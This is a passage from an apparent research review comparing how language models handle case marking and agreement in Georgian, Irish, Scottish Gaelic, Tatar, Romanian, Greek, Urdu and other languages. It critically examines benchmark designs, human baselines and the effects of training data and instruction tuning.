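All five masked models did worst on the ergative. Even HPLT-BERT-ka, which was trained only on Georgian text, wasn't clearly better than guessing. It got 40% of its 50 ergative tests right, with a 95% interval of 28% to 54%. In past-tense sentences, the models got 89% of nominative objects right but only 24% of ergative subjects, so they didn't struggle with those sentences as a whole.

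Gallagher and Heyer conclude that models struggle with the ergative, but mGPT-ka is an important exception. This multilingual model, which had further training on Georgian, English and Russian, chose the right ergative form in 42 of 50 tests. That is a strong result because scoring whole sentences puts the ergative at a disadvantage in a left-to-right model. It scored lower on dative subjects, with 39 of 50, though a difference of three tests could easily be chance.

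It is unclear why mGPT-ka did so much better. It is the largest of the seven models, with about ten times as many parameters as GPT2-geo, which was also trained on Georgian but scored only 16% on the ergative. The two models also differ in training data, so size may not be the only reason. Gallagher and Heyer acknowledge that models may have seen some of the treebank sentences in training, which could have inflated the scores. The result still shows that their conclusion doesn't apply to every model, and they didn't test any of the much larger models available by then.

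Models also did better on Georgian agreement, scoring between about 87% and 98% on the 204 Georgian pairs from Jumelet and colleagues, which test whether the verb matches its subject. Most of these models are larger than the ones Gallagher and Heyer used, so the difference doesn't prove that Georgian case is harder than Georgian agreement.

### How much does the frequency of a form explain?

The Georgian treebank contains 11,438 nominative forms, 10,034 dative forms and 475 ergative forms. Average word-level accuracy follows the same order, at 88.6% for the nominative, 48.8% for the dative and 24.4% for the ergative. Gallagher and Heyer think the ergative is hard to learn because it is rare and has such a specific use.

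Frequency explains accuracy on the dative less well. The dative is only 12% less frequent than the nominative, but accuracy is 40 points lower. The treebank count includes every use of the dative, while the tests cover only subjects and objects, so a count of datives in just those two roles might be much lower.

The models' tendency to default to the nominative also widens the gap. When they chose the wrong case, they chose the nominative 83% of the time if the dative was correct and 74% of the time if the ergative was correct. The 88.6% for the nominative therefore probably overstates what the models have learned. On average, they gave correct dative nouns almost the same probability as correct nominative nouns (0.029 and 0.030), but gave correct ergative nouns only 0.008.

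Comparing cases within a language can't show that rarity causes the errors, because the ergative differs from the nominative in more than frequency. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) describes a more direct test, which used small models and two classes of verbs, one regular and one irregular, and varied the share of irregular verbs in the training data from 10% to 90%. Frequency mattered more than regularity in these models, which did poorly on whichever class was in the minority, even when it was the regular one. When 90% of the verbs were irregular, the models got 88% to 90% of the irregular forms right.

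Frequency also matters in much larger models. *YallaMorph* (2026), a test of Arabic word forms, reports that the best model was highly accurate on common forms but less accurate on rarer ones. Accuracy also depended strongly on how common a form's combination of grammatical features was, and less on how common the dictionary word was. This fits the Basque results, where even a common verb like "give" needs an auxiliary that rarely appears in training data.

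But rarity doesn't explain the Swahili errors well. The easier and harder tests use the same small vocabulary and prefixes, yet accuracy fell when more words came between the subject and the verb. Kryvosheieva and Levy don't report scores for each noun class, so rare classes may have caused additional errors. In Hindi, multilingual BERT preferred the form that was less common in the treebank, the opposite of what we would expect if frequency explained its preference.

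The Hindi and Urdu results also show that ergative marking isn't always difficult for models. Perfective verbs are common in both languages, so *ne* appears often, and most models use the aspect it requires. But *ne* is easier to recognize than a Georgian case ending, because it is a separate word that never changes. The tasks also differ, since the Hindi and Urdu tests give models *ne* and test the verb, while the Georgian tests give them the verb and test the case. A fairer comparison would have models choose between *ne* and another marker after a Hindi or Urdu subject, with the verb given.

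## Can models produce the right forms, and how do they compare with native speakers?

GPT-4o scored about as well on the Urdu pairs as native speakers, who chose the intended sentence 96.1% of the time. Speakers of Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Romanian have taken similar tests, with less consistent results. All of these tests offer a choice between prewritten forms. Most of the models did much worse when researchers had them write Greek forms themselves.

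### Irish and Scottish Gaelic

Irish marks some of its grammar at the beginning of words. An *h* after the first consonant shows that the sound has softened. For example, *bocht* ("poor") becomes *bhocht* after a feminine noun. But "poor girl" is *cailín bocht*, because *cailín* is a masculine noun despite its meaning. *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this phrase with the incorrect *cailín bhocht* in one of its 1,020 pairs.

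Three fluent speakers wrote the pairs, ten for each paradigm, by hand from grammar books, and at least two people reviewed each pair. The collection covers 11 broad features, and 120 of the pairs concern nouns and their cases. MultiBLiMP has only 28 Irish pairs.

Three native speakers then judged every pair and averaged 90.1%. GPT-5, the best of ten models, scored 73.5%, and the speakers beat every model on all 11 features. The 16.6% lead that the abstract reports "on average" is the speakers' lead over GPT-5 alone. The seven open models averaged 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

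The open models' scores probably understate their ability. McGiff and colleagues labelled the two sentences A and B and asked for a letter, instead of comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. When they added five solved examples to the prompt, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 47.2% to 68.7%. Five examples are too few to teach Irish grammar, so the model must already have been more capable than its first score suggested. GPT-5's score rose to 81.1%, and it had to answer with little or no reasoning in every version of the test.

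McGiff and colleagues take the speakers' score of 90.1% as confirmation that the pairs are unambiguous, but the speakers departed from the answer key in about one answer in ten, and their rate of agreement with one another was only 77%. Some of their "errors" may be normal usage where they live, because the key follows the official written standard and makes no allowance for dialects.

The newest models in the Irish study are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. *GaelEval* (Devine, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) tests later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on Scottish Gaelic, a close relative of Irish. Its grammar test has 120 multiple-choice questions. In one, the model must choose the right form of "the blood" in "Mary saw the blood". The correct answer is *an fhuil*, and the wrong answers include *na fala*, which means "of the blood".

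| Group or model | Score on Gaelic grammar |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 83.3% |
| Advanced speakers (7) | 82.6% |
| All fluent speakers (30) | 78.1% |
| Native speakers from early childhood (12) | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% |

The models' scores are for instructions in Gaelic. With English instructions, Gemini scored 80.0% and GPT-5 71.7%.

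Devine and colleagues report that Gemini significantly outperformed the fluent speakers, whose average has a 95% interval of 73.9% to 82.2%. That interval accounts for chance variation in which speakers took part, but not in which questions they answered. Gemini got 100 of 120 questions right, so its score has a margin of error of almost seven percentage points. These results suggest that Gemini did about as well as fluent speakers on this test, but the speakers might score higher than Gemini on another 120 questions.

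Surprisingly, people who learned Gaelic at home before the age of five scored almost 12 points lower than advanced speakers, most of whom started as adults. Devine and colleagues suggest that the questions include formal and rare constructions that people are more likely to meet in a classroom. The groups are small, and the participants volunteered through social media. Still, a model that scores higher than native speakers on such a test may only be better at textbook grammar.

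The scores on particular topics fit this explanation. On five items about relative clauses, speakers averaged 53% and Gemini about 80%. On ten items about forming questions and tags (like "isn't it?"), which people use constantly in conversation, speakers averaged 85% and Gemini 50%.

GPT-5 came much closer to native speakers' performance on the Gaelic test than on the Irish one. This doesn't show that it is better at Gaelic, because the Gaelic test left its reasoning at the default setting. Default settings may also explain why the newer GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.

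### Small models trained on Tatar

Tatar is a Turkic language with about five million speakers, written in Cyrillic. *TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026), published in September, contains 1,248 Tatar sentence pairs covering 16 phenomena. Fifteen of these phenomena come from *TurBLiMP*, a Turkish benchmark with 1,000 pairs per phenomenon. *TurBLiMP* also includes sentence ratings from 30 Turkish speakers on a seven-point scale. For *TatBLiMP*, a native speaker only approved the pairs, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

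Several of the phenomena involve case and agreement. One test replaces the accusative *härkemne*, "everyone", with the dative *härkemgä* after a verb that needs the accusative. Another changes the subject from plural to singular but leaves the verb plural. The one phenomenon that isn't in the Turkish set is that Tatar nouns stay singular after numbers. "Five books" is *bish kitap*, literally "five book", and the faulty version adds the plural ending, as in Russian and English.

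According to the paper's full description, about 26% of the correct sentences come from existing prose and poetry, 32% are adapted from Turkish test sentences, and Saetov and Gaynullin composed the remaining 42% from words and phrases that they had checked in a text collection. The abstract, however, describes every correct sentence as coming from Tatar literary prose.

| Model | Parameters | Trained or tuned specifically on Tatar | Accuracy | Accuracy adjusted for length |
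|---|---|---|---|---|
| TATlit | 478 million | Yes, from scratch | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| Goldfish | 125 million | Yes, from scratch | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Tweety | 7 billion | Yes, adapted from Mistral | 95.6% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | No | 92.4% | 83.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | No | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | No, but officially supports Tatar | 81.1% | 70.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | No | 80.3% | 67.7% |
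| mGPT | 1.3 billion | Yes, lightly | 73.6% | 63.9% |

Saetov and Gaynullin conclude that focused training on Tatar matters more than model size. Goldfish is good evidence for this, since it was trained on at most one gigabyte of Tatar text and outscored a model almost a thousand times larger. The top model, TATlit, specialises in literary Tatar, and its training data may have included some of the test's literary sentences, but Goldfish did just as well without that specialisation.

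It is harder to explain why mGPT, which also had extra training on Tatar, scored lower than models that had none. Saetov and Gaynullin attribute this to how light the training was, but they don't report the amounts of Tatar text, so readers can't check. The large models also differ from the small ones in more than their training text. For example, gpt-oss-120b was further trained to reason and follow instructions, and similar training lowered the Gemma models' scores in Urdu. The Basque result described earlier is better evidence for the effect of training on a language, because it compared a single small model before and after it trained on a mixture that included Basque.

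Adjusting for length by dividing by the number of bytes lowers the top two models' accuracy by less than two points, but lowers gpt-oss-120b's by almost 13. In some tests, such as the one with *bish kitap*, the faulty sentence is longer, so a model can score the correct one higher just because it is shorter. The large drops suggest that part of the big models' accuracy came from length rather than knowledge of Tatar.

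The four large models that Saetov and Gaynullin call "frontier" models are all open models that anyone can download. The newest is Gemma 4, from 2026, and the study includes no closed commercial systems. It also doesn't give a full breakdown by phenomenon. It reports scores for individual phenomena only for Qwen3, which scored 51.2% on where a question word can stand in relation to a participle clause, 70.0% on irregular verb forms and 70.1% on subject–verb agreement. The models trained on Tatar were close to perfect on most phenomena and had trouble mainly with reflexives and subordinate clauses.

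These high scores don't measure vowel harmony, a part of Tatar grammar that speakers notice immediately. The vowels in an ending have to match those in the word, so "books" is *kitaplar*, not *kitaplär*. Every form in the collection is a real word, as in BLiMP, so no pair tests this rule. But a model that writes Tatar has to apply it in almost every word with an ending.

### Object marking and case in Romanian

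*BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for small specialised models in Romanian. On 508 handwritten test items, the Romanian models RoGPT2 and RoBERT, each with under 125 million parameters, scored 90.4% and 92.3%. The multilingual models EuroLLM-9B and Salamandra-7B both scored about 82%. Native speakers, at least 50 per item, averaged 96%.

Romanian, like Urdu, marks some direct objects and not others. The marker is *pe*, and its use depends partly on whether the object is a person, an animal or a thing. Native speakers scored lowest on this topic, at 81.4%, while RoBERT scored 92.3%. RoBERT also scored higher than speakers on genitive and dative forms (100% versus 98.4%) and on subject–verb agreement (98.4% versus 95.7%).

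RoBERT didn't necessarily outperform the speakers, because the model and the speakers judged different sentences. The speakers' scores come from about ten handwritten items per topic, and the models' scores come from about 130, most of which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote. Popa and colleagues kept only the generated pairs on which their annotators fully agreed, which removed the unclear cases that lower human scores. They warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

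Small models Popa and colleagues trained on one to ten million words scored between 30% and 46% on the same object-marking topic, with most scores well below chance. The newest model they tested is a December 2025 release of EuroLLM-9B.

### Choosing a form and writing it

A multiple-choice question offers only a few forms, so a model can sometimes find the answer by ruling out the others. A writer has to choose from every form the language allows, which for a Greek verb means around a hundred.

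*MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, July 2026) tests both abilities with the same 500 items, of which 300 are on verbs, 100 on nouns and 100 on adjectives. Half of the items require a single form, such as the genitive singular of a noun. The other half require a whole table, such as all six persons of a verb in one tense.

In the recognition test, researchers give the model four candidates and check which one it assigns the highest probability. In the production test, the model gets the same question without the candidates and has to write the answer. The accents must be right too, because *nómos* means "law" and *nomós* means "prefecture". If Greek allows two forms, as with *páfsis* and *páfseos*, "of the cessation", either one is accepted.

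Most of the words are uncommon. A model's training data may contain the past tense of a common verb thousands of times, so getting it right doesn't prove that the model has learned the rule. Other researchers have used invented words for this purpose, but Perros and colleagues preferred real ones.

Recognition scores are higher partly because a guess among four candidates is right 25% of the time, whereas guessing hardly ever produces the exact form. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its recognition score r is:

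r = k + (1 − k) / 4

Solving for k gives (r − 0.25) / 0.75, which the third column of the table shows.

| Model | Recognition | Recognition without guesses | Forms written correctly | Items with every form correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 | 91.2% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Sophea-Titan-1 | 84.2% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.8% | 75.7% | 72.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 52.0% | 68.5% | 52.6% |
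| EuroLLM-22B | 83.6% | 78.1% | 38.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.4% | 69.9% | 52.3% | 35.0% |
| Krikri-8B | 81.6% | 75.5% | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| Meltemi-7B | 76.8% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 13.6% |

The first two models belong to Sophea AI, the Greek company where the paper's authors work. Sophea-Genesis-1 scored 84%, and the company's other model, which the paper calls "the strongest baseline", scored 71.4%. The best outside model scored 63.0%.

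EuroLLM, Krikri and Qwen3.6 all scored between 81% and 84% on recognition, but Qwen3.6 completed about twice as many items correctly as Krikri. The recognition scores would therefore be very little help in choosing a model to write Greek.

For the best model, Sophea-Genesis-1, the gap between recognising and writing correct forms comes from the strict scoring of whole tables. On the 250 items that require one form, the model recognised 90.0% and wrote 89.2% correctly. On the 250 tables, it recognised 92.4% but wrote only 78.8% without a mistake. Because one wrong form fails the whole table, a model that got each form right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 74% of six-form tables.

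Strict scoring can't explain Krikri's result, because the model got only 30.5% of the individual forms right. Trouble following the instructions doesn't seem to explain it either, since Krikri did well on a separate English test of instruction following. Krikri and Meltemi were both built specifically for Greek, and Perros and colleagues suspect that both rely more on memorised forms than on rules. Meltemi may also have had trouble with the format, since it followed only 35.1% of the instructions in the same English test.

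Only Gemma 4 wrote forms about as well as it recognised them, possibly because the recognition test underestimated it. Perros and colleagues used the chat format that instruction-tuned models expect for the production test but not for the recognition test. In the recognition setup, Gemma scored only 63.3% on an English knowledge test, well below its 81.8% on a Greek one.

The company made Sophea-Genesis-1 by training Qwen3.6-27B further, which raised the share of fully correct items from 63.0% to 84.0%. Perros and colleagues excluded the test's words from the word-form part of that training, but they keep the training data private, so nobody outside the company can check how closely its exercises resembled the test. Training can therefore greatly improve performance on this kind of task, but the test doesn't measure how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary writing.

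The newest outside models are Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, both from 2026. Perros and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to draft the items, which a linguist then corrected, but they didn't test it or any other closed model. They also report no scores for Greek speakers, so it is unclear whether 84% is above or below what an educated Greek would score on such uncommon words.

Translation also tests production. Devine and colleagues had models translate transcripts of a Gaelic podcast and measured how closely the wording matched professional translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 Mini scored 69.6 when translating into English and 49.2 into Gaelic. Some of this difference comes from the measure, which treats a word with the wrong ending as entirely wrong and so penalises Gaelic more than English. But Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored about 71 in both directions, so a large gap isn't inevitable. The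 transcripts are on a public website, so models may have seen them in training.

### Knowing about a grammar

The Greek items also require some knowledge of grammatical terms, because the test uses terms such as "genitive singular" to specify the form. A Greek child can say *páfsis* in the right place without knowing that term.

Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, tested explicit knowledge of grammar. They turned each feature in the World Atlas of Language Structures, which contains Comrie's counts of case systems, into a multiple-choice question, such as whether a language has one word for both "hand" and "arm". The atlas records 192 features for 2,660 languages, though most languages have entries for only some of them.

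GPT-4o got 36.7% of the answers right, Llama-3.3-70B 26.5% and Gemma 3 27B 24.6%. Random guessing would score 23.4%, and always giving the most common answer to each question would score 53.9%. The models' averages are low partly because more than 80% of the languages have almost no digital text. GPT-4o scored 25.4% on Maricopa, a language of Arizona, but 66.5% on Finnish and 70.2% on Hebrew.

Gemma 3 27B answered only 39.2% of the questions about English correctly, and Llama-3.3-70B answered 50.3%. Both models write fluent English, so these scores must understate how well the models handle English grammar. One question is whether English has a small, average or large number of consonants, which most native speakers couldn't answer without looking it up.

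Describing a rule to a model can still help it choose the right form. When McGiff and colleagues added a short description of the relevant Irish rule to each question, most models improved, as GPT-4o did in Urdu.

The newest model Arčon and colleagues tested is Gemma 3, from 2025. Later models may have learned far more about well-documented languages, since reference grammars are the kind of text they are trained on.

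In *LLM Probe*, Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl (2026) tested similar knowledge of Tigrinya, a Semitic language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. They built a dictionary of 7,234 English–Tigrinya entries and had eight models label the grammatical features of Tigrinya words, for instance as "noun, singular, masculine". Scores ranged from 70.5% for Falcon-10B to 77.0% for mT5-large.

These figures are hard to interpret because Teklehaymanot and colleagues don't report what a model would score by always giving the most common label. If most entries are singular, a model could score well by always answering "singular". In another of their tests, models had to match English words with Tigrinya ones. Five models scored exactly 100% and the other three below 1%, which looks more like a problem with the format of the answers than a difference in knowledge. The models are also small and several generations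 old, with Falcon-10B among the newest. None of the tests requires models to inflect a Tigrinya word, so the study doesn't show whether they can.

### Models as graders

Native speakers need a lot of time to check free writing, so researchers often have a language model grade it instead. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) examines whether such grades are consistent in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, three related languages with many case endings.

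They had six models write customer-service conversations in each language from the same instructions. GPT-5-mini then graded 100 conversations per model and language, giving up to four points for grammar and up to three for coherence. If the six models are equally good in all three languages relative to each other, a reliable grader should rank them in the same order each time. Six models make 15 pairs, and Kendall's τ (the Greek letter tau) measures how many of those pairs stay in the same order:

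τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 15

It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

For grammar, τ was between 0.84 and 0.93. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest average grades in all three languages (3.17 to 3.57), and Command-R had the lowest (1.50 to 1.65). Translating the grading instructions into Estonian changed the average grammar grades by at most 0.04 points. Chung and Freienthal conclude that people can confidently use a model's grammar grades to compare models across these languages.

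That goes further than the evidence, because a grader can be consistent and still be wrong. If GPT-5-mini missed every wrong case ending but marked down clumsy wording, it could still rank the six models in the same order each time. Checking this requires human grades for grammar, which Chung and Freienthal did not collect. Three Estonian speakers rated 100 conversations, but only for coherence and fluency, and their agreement was fair at best. The six models also differed a great deal in quality, which makes them easier to rank than two good models that make different mistakes.

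The grades also can't show which language a model writes best. All six models got lower grammar grades in Estonian than in Finnish or Hungarian. This may be because their Estonian is worse or because GPT-5-mini grades Estonian more strictly.

Chung and Freienthal report that the models' coherence rankings were inconsistent across languages, with τ between −0.38 and 0.28 in their detailed results. But their average grades put the models in nearly the same order in every language, and calculating τ from those averages gives 0.80 to 0.87. The figures in the paper's main text also differ from those in its appendix, so the claim that coherence grades are unreliable needs rechecking.

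The newest model that wrote conversations is Claude Sonnet 4. Chung and Freienthal also tried other graders, including GPT-5.1, but only on sorting conversations by features such as industry and type of problem, not on grammar.

Grammar grades also don't measure how natural a text sounds. The Estonian speakers found many conversations logical but unnatural, with phrases that seemed translated from English. One support agent introduces himself with *Harald siin* ("Harald here"), where an Estonian would more likely say *Mina olen Harald* ("I am Harald"). Both phrases have correct endings, so both would pass a test of inflection.

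## Why do models do worse in some languages: too little text, the way words are split, or the grammar?

A model might score lower in one language than in another because it was trained on less text in that language, because its tokenizer splits the words awkwardly, or because the grammar is harder to learn. Most of the tests described so far can't separate these causes, since each language has its own test. MultiBLiMP applies one procedure to 101 languages, which makes its scores easier to compare, although the procedure suits some grammars better than others.

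### One procedure for 101 languages

Jumelet and colleagues make their pairs in four automatic steps:

1. Extract sentences. A program searches Universal Dependencies, a collection of 296 treebanks with a shared set of labels, for nouns labelled as the subject of a verb. It skips subjects like "Ram and Sita", whose parts may differ in gender or number.
2. Validate the agreement. The program counts how often subjects and verbs match in each language and discards any kind of agreement that speakers don't consistently use.
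3. Inflect the verb. It looks up a different form, so that "he is" becomes "he are" or "he am". The forms come from UniMorph, a database of inflected words in 183 languages, and from the treebanks themselves.
4. Balance the pairs. It keeps at most 100 for each kind of agreement and favours unusual sentences. If 90% of the candidates had the subject next to the verb and 10% had it further away, the program would be nine times as likely to pick any given sentence of the second kind.

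There were 1.4 million pairs before the last step. The published paper gives the final total as 128,321, but its counts for the individual languages add up to 121,305. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026), a later study that reuses the pairs, also reports a total of 121,305.

Turkish shows why the second step is necessary. Speakers often use a singular verb with a plural subject, so the filter drops pairs with plural subjects. Singular subjects take a singular verb 97.5% of the time when they come before the verb and 98.2% of the time when they come after it, so the filter keeps those pairs. The remaining pairs are valid, but a model that always preferred singular verbs would get every Turkish number pair right.

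In a small treebank, few match rates can differ significantly from the 90% threshold, so the filter keeps doubtful cases. For 14 of the 101 languages, no kind of agreement had a match rate significantly above 90%.

### How the filter handles Urdu

Jumelet and colleagues calculate match rates separately for subjects before and after the verb, but not for subjects in different cases. They acknowledge that agreement can depend on more than word order and leave finer distinctions to future work. Case matters in Urdu because a verb never agrees with a subject marked with *ne*.

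Suppose that 30% of the subjects in a treebank have *ne*, and that the verb always matches a bare subject. A verb can match a subject with *ne* only by coincidence. This should happen more often with masculine subjects, since default agreement is masculine, so suppose it happens 70% of the time with masculine subjects and 30% with feminine ones. The match rates, based on these invented figures, would be:

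Masculine subjects = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 91%

Feminine subjects = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 79%

With enough sentences, the filter would keep the gender pairs with masculine subjects and drop those with feminine ones, even though Urdu verbs agree with bare subjects of either gender. A model that favoured masculine verbs would then look better than it is. This could be one reason Llama-3-8B did much better on these Urdu pairs than on UrBLiMP's agreement pairs. The paper doesn't give the match rates for Urdu, which would show whether this happened.

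Sentences with *ne* could also end up in the test. In *Nadya ne gari chalayi hai*, "Nadya has driven a car", the subject and the verb are both feminine, so the program could wrongly treat this as subject agreement and change the verb to the masculine *chalaya*. The new sentence is ungrammatical, as intended, but only because the verb should agree with *gari*, "car", which is also feminine. A model that wrongly matched the verb to Nadya would still pass.

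### Similar scores in English, different scores elsewhere

Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models. Llama-3-70B and the Gemma 3 27B base model did best, both averaging 90.2%. The table below groups the languages by how common they are in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The low-resource group is the least common 60% of the languages, and the high-resource group is the most common 10%.

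| Base model | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.2% | 90.3% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 74.4% | 84.6% | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 72.6% | 92.0% | 95.7% | 99.4% |

All five models score nearly perfectly in English, so their English scores don't predict how well they do in other languages. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has the best English score in the table but the worst scores on mid- and high-resource languages.

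These results cover only agreement between a subject and its verb or participle. No pair is designed to test case, oblique forms or agreement with an object. Indo-European languages dominate the collection because they have many of the treebanks and this kind of agreement is common in them. The number of pairs ranges from 4,615 in Old Russian to seven in Gujarati, and 15 languages have fewer than 50. All the models in the published results scored 100% in Gujarati, and none of them got more than one of the nine pairs right in Tupinambá, a language once spoken in Brazil.

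Small sets like these have a large effect if every language counts equally. Equal weighting would lower Gemma 3 27B's published average from 90.2% to about 83%. Chen and Jumelet weight languages equally and report 84.2% for the same model.

Both of the top models do comparatively well on Urdu, scoring 97.5%. Although researchers usually call Urdu low-resource, Chen and Jumelet put it in the second-highest of their four tiers, among languages with one to 100 billion tokens in Common Crawl. Their lowest tier includes ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite, and minority languages such as Erzya and Karelian, so low scores in that tier don't imply that models struggle with Urdu agreement.

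### Small models that read only one language

Every model in the table did better in more common languages, but this doesn't prove that the amount of text was the cause. Uncommon languages might have harder grammar, or their treebanks might contain more mistakes.

The Goldfish models help separate these possibilities. Each was trained on at most one gigabyte of text in a single language, and together they cover 70 of the 101 languages. (The paper gives their size as 125 million parameters in its results but 500 million in its description.) Jumelet and colleagues used a regression to find out what affects how strongly a model prefers the correct sentence. Llama-3-70B and Gemma 3 27B had stronger preferences in more common languages. The Goldfish models, which were trained on similar amounts of text in each language, did not. If hard grammar or faulty sentence pairs were the main problem in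 uncommon languages, the Goldfish models should have had weaker preferences there too.

The control isn't perfect. Some languages have less than a gigabyte of available text, and 31 languages have no Goldfish model.

| Language | Goldfish | Llama-3-70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sami | 96.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Wolof | 97.0% | 86.1% | 85.0% |
| Erzya | 73.7% | 56.9% | 52.6% |
| Faroese | 99.6% | 88.4% | 94.8% |
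| Marathi | 95.2% | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| Catalan | 97.7% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Urdu | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| English | 96.4% | 99.0% | 98.6% |

In 14 languages, including the first six in the table, the Goldfish model was significantly better than every other model. The high scores in Northern Sami and Wolof also suggest that most of the pairs in those languages are sound. In Urdu, Goldfish was about a point behind the two large models, so these pairs show no sign that sharing a model with other languages lowers performance in Urdu.

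Catalan complicates the explanation because Llama-3-70B did slightly worse on it than Goldfish. Catalan is fairly common online, so Llama was probably trained on at least as much of it. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that models learn a language's grammar less well when that language is only a tiny part of the training mix. They can't tell whether the cause is the amount of text, its quality, or the need to fit many languages into one model. The same question applies to the small models trained on Tatar.

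However, a language doesn't need a large share of the training text. *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages at once. Half of the text was English, and each of the other languages made up one sixteenth. After 9.5 billion tokens, including about 600 million in each of the smaller languages, the model scored above 90% on all six MultiBLiMP languages tested.

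Adeeba and colleagues' search corpus alone has about 735 million tokens of Urdu, so there should be enough Urdu text to learn basic subject–verb agreement. But Urdu might need more text than the six languages did. Those were English, German and four closely related Romance languages, where training on one may have helped the model learn the others, and the text came from collections filtered for quality.

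The stage at which a model is trained on a language may also matter. Jumelet and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with two models of similar size that had extra training in certain languages. EuroLLM 9B was trained on its 32 languages during initial training and significantly outperformed Llama in 19 of them. Aya 8B was trained on its 18 languages later, when it was being taught to follow instructions, and significantly outperformed Llama's instruction-tuned version in eight. The models also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that adding languages during initial training helps more.

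Increasing model size also helped, but it didn't remove the gap. Llama-3-70B was significantly better than Llama-3-8B in 48 languages, though never by more than ten points, and significantly worse in none.

### Newer models and the cost of further training

Chen and Jumelet repeated the test with newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The table shows results averaged across the largest model from each of six families.

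| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1–100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million–1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

Newer models have hardly narrowed the gap. The base version of Gemma 4 31B scored 68.6% in the lowest tier, two points more than Gemma 3 27B. Both scored about 99% in the highest tier.

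The drop after instruction tuning looks smallest in the lowest tier, but those models had less to lose, since guessing would score 50%. Chen and Jumelet therefore measure the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears:

Share lost = (base accuracy − tuned accuracy) / (base accuracy − 50%)

Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell by 3.0 points in English, from 99.2%, and by 7.9 points in Hebrew, from 92.2%. It lost about 6% of its above-chance accuracy in English and 19% in Hebrew. This loss averaged 7.1% in the highest tier and 20.6% in the lowest.

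Part of the reason is that models have weaker preferences in uncommon languages, and a weak preference is easier to reverse. But even among pairs where the base model's preferences were equally strong, the odds of losing a correct answer were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest tier as in the highest. Models were also more likely to lose correct answers on rare grammatical forms. Gemma 4 31B lost 37.4% of its correct answers on the dual, a form for exactly two, and 11.7% on the third person.

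A model can score lower after instruction tuning without losing its grammatical ability. Chen and Jumelet gave base models plain sentences but put the same sentences in a chat format for the tuned models. Gemma 4 31B's average on this probability-based test fell from 85.6% to 76.1%. When it was prompted to choose the correct sentence, its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%. Much of its grammatical ability had evidently survived tuning, even though the probabilities no longer reflected it.

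Adding a short introduction, such as "This is a sentence in German" written in German, also raised the scores. Chen and Jumelet found that tuned models gained most in low-resource languages, and concluded that probabilities alone underestimate models' knowledge of these languages. Averaged over all languages, an introduction in the language being tested raised the base models' accuracy by 2.1 points, and one in English raised it by 1.7 points. For many models, the main benefit may come from the introduction identifying the language.

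### Plurals of invented words

Another way to compare the effects of text and grammar is to test models on invented words that they have never read. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) did this in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, with 30 words in each of English, Spanish, Greek and Catalan. They adapted the wug test, which psychologists first used to find out whether children could form the plural "wugs" from the made-up word "wug". Models and people read that one "sottle" and then another had appeared in a garden, and had to complete "Now there are two ...".

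Pantelidou and colleagues compared two possible explanations for the models' accuracy. One was a complexity score, based on how much grammatical information a language expresses and how much of that it expresses with endings. The other was the number of speakers, which they used as a substitute for the unknown amount of training text.

| Language | Complexity score | Speakers | Human accuracy | Models' rank |
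|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.41 | 488 million | 95.7% | 1 |
| English | 0.29 | 1.5 billion | 84.8% | 2 |
| Greek | 0.49 | 12 million | 94.8% | 3 |
| Catalan | 0.42 | 8 million | 90.9% | 4 |

The number of speakers fitted the results better than complexity did, with an AIC (a measure of fit where lower is better) of 277.9 compared with 290.7.

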